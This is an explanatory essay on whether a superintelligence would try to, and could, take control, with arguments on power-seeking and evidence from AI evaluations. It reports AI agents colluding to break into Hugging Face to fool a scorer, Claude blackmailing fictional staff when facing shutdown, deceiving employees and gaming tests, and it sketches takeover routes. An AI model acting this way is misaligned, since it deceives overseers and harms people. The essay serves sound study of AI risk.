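# Superintelligence and human survival: how likely extinction or disempowerment is, and whether the benefits justify the risk

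## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work, from physics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but companies and governments are trying to get closer. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI of at least human level (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

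Some researchers argue that a superintelligence would take control of the world and either kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's say in its own future. Others think this is unlikely. Still others are willing to accept a considerable risk because a superintelligence might also cure most diseases and make people vastly richer. People therefore disagree about both how large the risk is and how much risk the benefits would justify. They confuse both disputes when they use "AI risk" to mean several different outcomes, or quote probabilities given in answer to different questions.

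### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though writers differ over which people it must match. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least equal to that of "the most competent humans" on most cognitive tasks. Looser definitions require only ordinary competence, and a few authors hold that AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence would far exceed all of these standards. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The difference matters because an AI that equals a good engineer could not necessarily outwit all the engineers, soldiers and officials who might try to stop it.

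An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. Here, a "goal" is whatever outcome the system's actions reliably steer toward, and the word doesn't imply that the system feels anything. For example, a company might train a system to keep customers happy, but the system actually steers toward high satisfaction scores. The two goals coincide until the system gets a chance to edit the scores, which it could do without any malice. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the harm a system does depends on its abilities, the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it, so the popular question of whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong one. Alignment doesn't guarantee a good result either, because an AI that obeys a tyrant is aligned if its developers built it to do so.

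Takeover means that AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes. A misaligned AI that steals money or sabotages a laboratory has not taken over, because it holds too little power. If a dictator conquers the world with obedient AI systems, that is not an AI takeover either, because a human holds the power. A society can also lose control without a takeover, by willingly handing one decision after another to AI systems until it can no longer take those decisions back.

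### Four outcomes

Extinction means that every human being dies. A catastrophe that killed 99% of today's roughly 8 billion people would still leave about 80 million, close to the population of Germany, spread over many countries and climates. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that an argument that humanity will go extinct must describe a terrible disaster and also explain why nobody interrupts it and why no group anywhere survives and adapts. Extinction could also happen without killing, because a population that could no longer have children would die out through old age.

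Extinction refers to how many people die, whether or not an AI intends their deaths. Genocide is the deliberate destruction of a group, so applied to AI it means the intentional killing of humanity or most of it. The killing is intentional whether the AI kills people as an end in itself or as a means, for instance because living people could switch it off. If an AI instead covers the planet with power stations and factories until the waste heat makes the surface uninhabitable, the deaths are a side effect, even if the AI foresaw every one of them. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the AI's plan would fail if everyone somehow survived. A plan to get rid of the people who could switch the AI off would fail, but a plan to run factories would not.

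International law makes a similar distinction. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists acts such as killing members of a group, and counts them as genocide only when they are committed with "intent to destroy" all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group because it is that group. The AI with the factories kills people of every nation and religion, but it does not aim to destroy any of those groups, so strictly speaking it does not commit genocide, however many people die. The clause closest to its conduct covers ruinous conditions of life, but that clause also requires intent, in the words "deliberately inflicting" and "calculated to bring about". International courts have generally required that the perpetrator aim to destroy the group, so the AI's knowledge that its acts would do so would probably not be enough.

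Even deliberate killing by an AI fits the United Nations definition of genocide awkwardly. Humanity as a whole is not one of the four kinds of group in the definition, and a machine that killed people for being in its way would arguably not target any nation or religion as such. The article on punishment applies to "persons", which covers a human being who uses an AI to commit genocide but hardly the AI itself. The distinction between genocide and mass death as a side effect matters for the argument because evidence that an AI does not aim to harm people makes genocide less likely but does not change the likelihood of mass death as a side effect.

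Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future. A common comparison is with chimpanzees, whose survival depends mostly on what humans do with the forests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity, and that it could happen without any acute disaster, through slow delegation to AI systems that institutions come to depend on. People who delegate still keep their power as long as they can overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement, even if they seldom do. Disempowerment is harder to recognize than mass death because the people living through it would have to judge whether their loss of power was permanent.

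These outcomes overlap. Genocide and mass death as a side effect may each end in extinction or leave survivors, who may or may not recover control. Writers often use a broader term, existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, include a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover. A forecaster's estimate for existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as their estimate for extinction, and it may be much higher. A disaster that killed several billion people but allowed a full recovery would not count as existential, because the term depends on whether the loss is permanent, not on how much people suffer.

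### How likely, and given what

"How likely is an AI catastrophe?" may mean how likely it is by some date, such as 2100, or how likely it is if people build a superintelligence. The answers can differ greatly because the second assumes that a superintelligence is built. The second is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing, A, given that another, B, is true. Mathematicians write it P(A|B) and define it as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B.

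Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures running up to 2100. In 400 of them people build a superintelligence, and in 100 of those 400 a catastrophe follows. Suppose that the other 600 contain no AI catastrophe. Then the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, while the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is 100 in 400, or 25%. The two figures fit together by multiplication:

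P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(superintelligence by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | superintelligence by 2100) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

A second forecaster might also answer "10% by 2100", but think that people will build a superintelligence in only 100 of the 1,000 futures and that all 100 end in catastrophe. Despite giving the same answer, the two forecasters disagree about whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

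The conditional figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to build superintelligence. A low probability by some date may only reflect confidence that people will hold back, and it would be circular to cite that confidence as a reason to go ahead. The figure by date is more useful for judging how much danger the world is in, all things considered. Conditional figures also depend on the exact condition. "Given that a company builds a superintelligence by 2030 with present methods" is very different from "given that anyone ever builds one", which includes futures with decades of safety research.

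Deciding what to do requires assigning values to the possible outcomes as well as probabilities. The usual method is to calculate expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose an AI project has a 95% chance of saving 100 million lives and a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected gain is 95 million lives and the expected loss is 400 million, so the expected value is minus 305 million. With the same stakes, the expected value is zero when the chance of catastrophe is about 1.2%. This is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building the AI is still justified under a given model. Nearly all the controversy is about what goes into the calculation. One can count years of life instead of lives, or include future generations. One can also reject the method's assumption that a 5% chance of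 losing everyone is exactly as bad as the certain loss of 400 million people.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

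Much of the later debate concerns that proviso, though the explosion itself is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues describe the modern version, in which AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, and helping to manufacture more of them. They cite skeptics who reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which take time.

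Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the worry about control into a systematic argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A central part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability or mechanism, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

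*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, makes a conditional claim about extinction specifically. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die, because those methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. The book does not predict a date.

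### AI in December 2026

Present AI systems fall short of superintelligence, but they can do long stretches of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon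 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original plot, and the November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. The models' judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

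The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is harder to tell how well the results apply to ordinary work. METR warns that the test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that the human times suit a newcomer better than an employee who knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

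Some evidence also bears on the first turn of Good's loop, in which AI speeds up the making of AI. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and found, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed several readings. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building their own successors, less than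 a year away. Naam, using figures from OpenAI and Google, sees a gap between forecast and practice that widens every month.

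## Whether a superintelligence would try to take control

Faster progress makes it more likely that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, but it leaves open what such a system would try to do. The argument that it would seek control doesn't depend on hatred or an inborn lust for power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A system can be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
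2. Training selects behavior. Many different goals would produce the behavior that developers reward, so the developers can't be sure which goals the finished system has.
3. Power helps with most goals. Whatever a system is after, it will usually get more of it by staying switched on and controlling more resources. This is instrumental convergence.
4. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore try to take control.

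The conclusion is only about the attempt to take control, which might fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a longer version of the argument with six premises, two of which concern motive. One is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. The other is that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think an attempt is practically certain.

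### Intelligence and goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains the orthogonality thesis as the claim that how intelligent an agent is has no intrinsic relationship to what it wants for its own sake. Bostrom's stock example is a machine that only wants to make paperclips. It could master physics and economics, and it would use both to make more paperclips. A milder, human example is an art forger and a museum's forgery expert, who may know exactly the same things about old paintings but use that knowledge for different ends.

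The obvious objection is that a superintelligence would also understand ethics, probably better than people do, and would act accordingly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a superintelligence with even an imperfect capacity for moral learning would conclude that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down. He tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumors so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right reasons.

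This shows that the model understood the order much as a person would. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because a system can recite moral reasons that don't affect its actions. So the orthogonality thesis is still tenable, but mainly because it is a weak claim. It is equally compatible with a benevolent superintelligence and a murderous one, and which one people get depends on how they build it.

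### What training leaves behind

Developers train a modern AI to predict huge amounts of human text and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. They don't write goals into it directly. In online material that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, any of which would also have got the barn painted. These preferences would lead to different behavior only later, when the AI had more options.

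Their best-known comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored genes that made more copies of themselves, but people didn't evolve a desire to copy their genes. They evolved other desires, such as the desire for sex, which led to children in their ancestors' world. Once people invented contraception, they could have sex without having children. What people wanted had always differed from what selection favored, but the difference hardly mattered until they were intelligent enough to act on it. If AI is similar, then good behavior during training is poor evidence of how a system will behave once it has become far more capable.

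Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but likely enough to be alarming, has made several objections to this comparison. Max Harms, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, has answered each of them. Adelstein's first objection is that evolution cannot look ahead, while people can anticipate new situations and train an AI for them. Harms agrees that this difference is real and gives some hope, but he argues that the trainers would have to prepare the AI for technologies that nobody has invented yet. His example is a digital copy of a person that edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it to decide how to treat such a being, just as nothing in the lives of early humans prepared them for condoms.

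Adelstein also points out that trainers can aim at the motive itself, whereas evolution selected for reproductive success and not for caring about it. Harms replies that reward depends on what the system does, so an AI that cares about people and one that has learned to please them can earn the same reward. Politeness, clicks on the "like" button and telling people what they want to hear all earn reward, but they would be bad ultimate goals for a superintelligence. Harms attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on human approval.

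Perhaps Adelstein's best point is that trainers can punish any move toward killing or disempowering people much more heavily than ordinary mistakes, so whatever misalignment remains should be less dangerous. Harms answers that trainers can only punish behavior that occurs during training, and he doubts that AI companies include takeover scenarios. If they did, a clever enough system might recognize the scenarios as artificial and learn only how to behave in tests.

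Evolution is a single case, so it can't show how often strong selection produces a mind with unwanted goals. Selective breeding is closer to AI training in one respect, because breeders can inspect the results and start again, and it has produced reliably gentle dogs. But no breed of dog has ever become more intelligent than its breeders, so this success doesn't settle the disputed question of what happens when an AI becomes more intelligent than the people training it.

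In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier doubts that an AI's goals would be as foreign as the book's phrase "strange alien purposes" suggests. The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, and when they misbehave, their motives are usually recognizable. For example, Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved like a jealous girlfriend toward a *New York Times* journalist. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he thought programmers would build AI by hand, so it is odd to cite present training methods as the reason for expecting them. Her objection counts against the claim that an AI's goals would be incomprehensible. It is less reassuring about whether an AI would seek power, since wanting to rule other people is a recognizable human motive.

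Thorstad objects that misalignment can be too slight to matter. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument works only if an AI gives far too little weight to humanity's loss of control, or cares so much about something else that the loss hardly counts. The known errors in trained goals are much smaller. One agent, whose task was to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that many such examples come from very simple systems, and he expects these errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. Harms believes that no existing AI is aligned and that present systems mostly seem friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Both predictions are about systems that don't exist yet, so the premise about training justifies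 uncertainty about an AI's goals, but not confidence that they will be terrible.

### Why power helps, and how much of it an agent would want

The basic idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek some of the same things, is hard to dispute. A machine that is switched off can't make paperclips, cure cancer or fetch coffee. Money, computing power and information are useful for nearly any goal. An agent also has a reason to stop others from changing its goals, because if they succeed, nobody may be left to pursue the old ones.

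Thorstad objects that people treat this idea as if it established a much stronger one. An agent may not seek power even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An agent that does seek power may want only a moderate amount, just as most people want a salary but few want to rule the world. The argument for a takeover depends on what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many different kinds of agent would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

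In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize power-seeking mathematically. They modeled an agent that moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each, and asked which choices are best for the agent under most ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose it can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of nine other states. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these ten states, shutting down has the highest reward in only one-tenth. In the rest, a patient agent does better by staying on. More generally, they proved that options which keep more possibilities open tend to be best for most reward assignments. They conjectured that an agent choosing the best options would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

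Thorstad replies to the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where all it does is count sheep. The same theorem implies that most agents would choose to enter this network. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

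Thorstad's deeper objection is that neither people nor AIs get their values by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those preferences would make him favor a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's. The objection seems right, but it only shows that the mathematics can't settle whether a superintelligence would try to take control, which depends on how well training works.

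Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the idea, works with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and its surroundings. He describes a position by the set of "lotteries" it offers, where a lottery is a probability for each possible outcome. Write L(A) for the lotteries an agent can bring about from position A. Position A gives more power than position B if L(A) contains everything in L(B) and something else besides. He then considers an agent that always chooses the highest expected value by its own lights, and whose goals are random in the sense that no outcome has a head start. He proves two results:

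- If L(A) contains L(B) and more, the agent is more likely to choose A than B.
- If A extends the agent's reach beyond B in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Real choices are rarely that simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have to choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed with the first power, but has an 83% chance with the second. An agent that only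 wants one outcome has a 33% chance of getting it with the first power and a 50% chance with the second. Predicting which power an agent would prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent's power approaches absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome it wanted would have no reason to prefer another position, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't have everything and take risks if they try. Even an agent within reach of such power might hold back if it already expected to get most of what it wanted, or if the likely losses from seizing power were too great.

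One person can have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict requires that the parties want different things and won't give way. A misaligned superintelligence would presumably meet both conditions. But Tarsney doesn't claim that such a system's goals will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether alignment will be hard.

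Tarsney's result therefore answers part of Thorstad's objection by explaining why a very capable agent might want all the power there is when a weaker one would settle for some. But it doesn't answer his bank robbery example, where his reason for not robbing the bank is that he objects to robbery. An AI with a strong enough aversion to seizing control wouldn't seize it, however useful that might be. The argument about motive depends mainly on whether training can instill such an aversion, and whether it would hold in a system far more capable than its trainers.

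### Amodei's objection and Häggström's answer

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes how training itself might teach an AI to seek power. Developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model might learn a general habit of gaining power and keep it after deployment. Harms believes something similar. In training, an AI that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail, so an AI that generalizes well should come to value resources and safety.

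Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof. He has worked with AI for more than ten years and thinks outsiders badly underestimate how often neat theories about its behavior turn out to be wrong. He objects most to the hidden assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models learn a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

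In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Amodei's dismissal as a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. Nobody denies that there are complications, he writes, but if years in the laboratory have taught Amodei why they should work out in humanity's favor, Amodei should tell the world the actual reasons. This is a fair demand. Amodei's point about personas is at least the beginning of a reason, but he doesn't show that personas would survive much heavier reinforcement learning, or that the selected persona would be safe.

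He rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, but he accepts a more moderate version of the worry. Models develop many strange behaviors, and as they become more capable, some of these may be both persistent and destructive. An AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, or take a moral idea to the point of killing people. It might even seek power because its persona enjoys power, rather than as a calculated means to another end.

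His examples come from experiments at Anthropic. After Anthropic trained Claude on data suggesting that the company was evil, the model deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude that it would soon be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. Models from other major developers often did the same. In a third experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments that rewarded cheating. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that cheating in those environments was welcome.

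This last result doesn't fully fit either side's view. The bad behavior spread far beyond what the training had rewarded, as pessimists would expect. But it spread through something like a self-image, with no sign that the model was reasoning about power, and a change of wording stopped it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

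The agents seem to have had a narrow motive, which was to cheat on a test. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any answer they had reached in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

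This is good evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in its weaker form. A high score on a test has nothing to do with power, yet the agents pursued it by gathering access, information and allies, and by trying to tamper with the records of what they had done. No developer had intended this. The attack also bears on Thorstad's faith in moral understanding. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Most of these agents had already looked for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't describe AI agents in general, but it does show that recognizing the attack as unethical did very little to keep them from joining.

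Helping one another was a second motive. Agents often risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they were often eager to help their "peers" even when it did nothing for their own task. This fits badly with the picture of an AI that pursues a single goal, but rather well with Amodei's humanlike personas. The motive doesn't make the agents any safer, because loyalty among 700 of them turned many separate acts of cheating into a joint attack.

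Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She bases this on how many agents cooperated, how long they kept at it and how willing they were to deceive. She thinks another jump of that size might lead agents to try to keep a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler interpretation, that the systems were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. This describes most of what happened well, but it doesn't explain the sacrifices. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only a system that tries very hard to complete a task.

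Thorstad asks for evidence of catastrophic ambition, and the incident provides none. The agents were trying to pass a test. In the cases METR saw where they reasoned about falsifying their records, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than the people in charge. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. Its account of their motives relies largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

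### What tests can show

Tests can measure how often models behave in ways that an incident has shown to be possible. Developers also use tests to compare models. Anthropic, for example, judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 behaved in tests in a way roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. It is harder to establish whether two models also behave alike when nobody is testing them.

A model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. According to Amodei, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes noticed when Anthropic was testing its alignment before release. He also says that when Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

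If one model oversteps its limits in 20 of 100 test scenarios and its successor does so in only 2, the successor may have better values, or it may just be better at recognizing tests. The two results alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

An AI can also mistake the real world for a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was accidentally working on the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. An AI could therefore do real damage without wanting power, because it believed its actions had no real effects.

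Neither the tests nor the Hugging Face attack gave any system a realistic chance of taking over the world, which by Tarsney's reasoning is when power would be most tempting. A system that passes up small chances to gain power is probably trustworthy, but nobody has yet tested one with a chance that large. Developers can't safely run that test on a superintelligence, and a convincing simulation would have to fool a system more intelligent than the simulation's designers.

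## Whether a superintelligence could take control

An AI that wanted control would still need the means to take and keep it. A takeover would succeed only if no government, army or company could reverse it. The AI would also have to keep its computers powered and repaired for years, using its own machines or the labor of people who couldn't or wouldn't stop working for it.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, besides raw capability, an AI acting on its own would need autonomy, access to important systems, persistence, strategic skill, and weak safeguards. They also warn that evidence for one step toward catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. Most of the current evidence is about capability, especially at hacking and persuasion.

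### Routes to control

Accounts of a takeover draw on four main sources of power, usually in combination. One is hacking, which could give an AI money, secrets and more hardware to run on. But an intruder loses a network once the owners notice and disconnect or rebuild it, and many useful things, such as rifles and wheat fields, aren't on a network. To gain total control mainly by hacking, an AI would have to hold so many essential systems at once that people couldn't retake them faster than it seized them.

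An AI could act through people by persuading them. To take control this way, it would need the cooperation of those who run armies, power stations and data centers, and it would have to keep that cooperation after others found out and began to argue against helping it.

An AI might also gain power because people come to depend on it. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes a common complaint that the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story has to work too hard, when in reality people would probably put it in charge themselves. Rendall and colleagues fear that competition between states will speed up the automation of warfare, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't automate launch decisions, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Delegated power becomes a takeover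 only when people can't take it back. The AI would therefore have to defend its position by force or make its removal so damaging that nobody attempts it.

Finally, an AI could run as many copies at once. It takes decades to raise and train an engineer, but anyone with spare hardware can copy a trained model, so Rendall and colleagues expect that AIs could eventually far outnumber people. Copies would make every other route to control easier. They would still need chips, which people own and can switch off. They would also have to coordinate, as the agents behind the Hugging Face attack did without any developer planning it.

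The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that takeover stories depend on a series of unlikely events, which makes the whole story very unlikely. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the book tries several paths at once and has backups for moves that fail. This is a good answer if the attempts are independent, but if the first failure alerts everybody, the backups become much less likely to work.

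### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better defended network whose designers had not planted a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. For GPT-6.2 Astra that was 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

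*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test, which used a network imitating that of a company doing sensitive research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. AISI gave them this goal and no further help. They formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

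The conditions favored the attackers. Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected internal services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks.

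Active defenders would have made the task harder, but not necessarily impossible. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency broke into two organizations. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases can't establish how often defenders fail, but they show that a security team won't always notice an intrusion.

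Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less dramatic than AISI's evaluation. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's test gave the model extra starting access and had no defenders, which may explain part of the difference. Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Evasion matters for a takeover because an AI that is easily detected can't keep control of the systems it has compromised.

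The AISI result is therefore strong evidence that AI can break into a well-built network cheaply and without human help, but only weak evidence about whether it could keep control of thousands of networks while their owners try to take them back, which nobody has tested.

### Changing people's minds

AI is already better than expert humans at persuasion in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinions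 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders had told them more falsehoods, which suggests they would also struggle to judge an AI's account of its own behavior.

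In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. But the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months, and its influence on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

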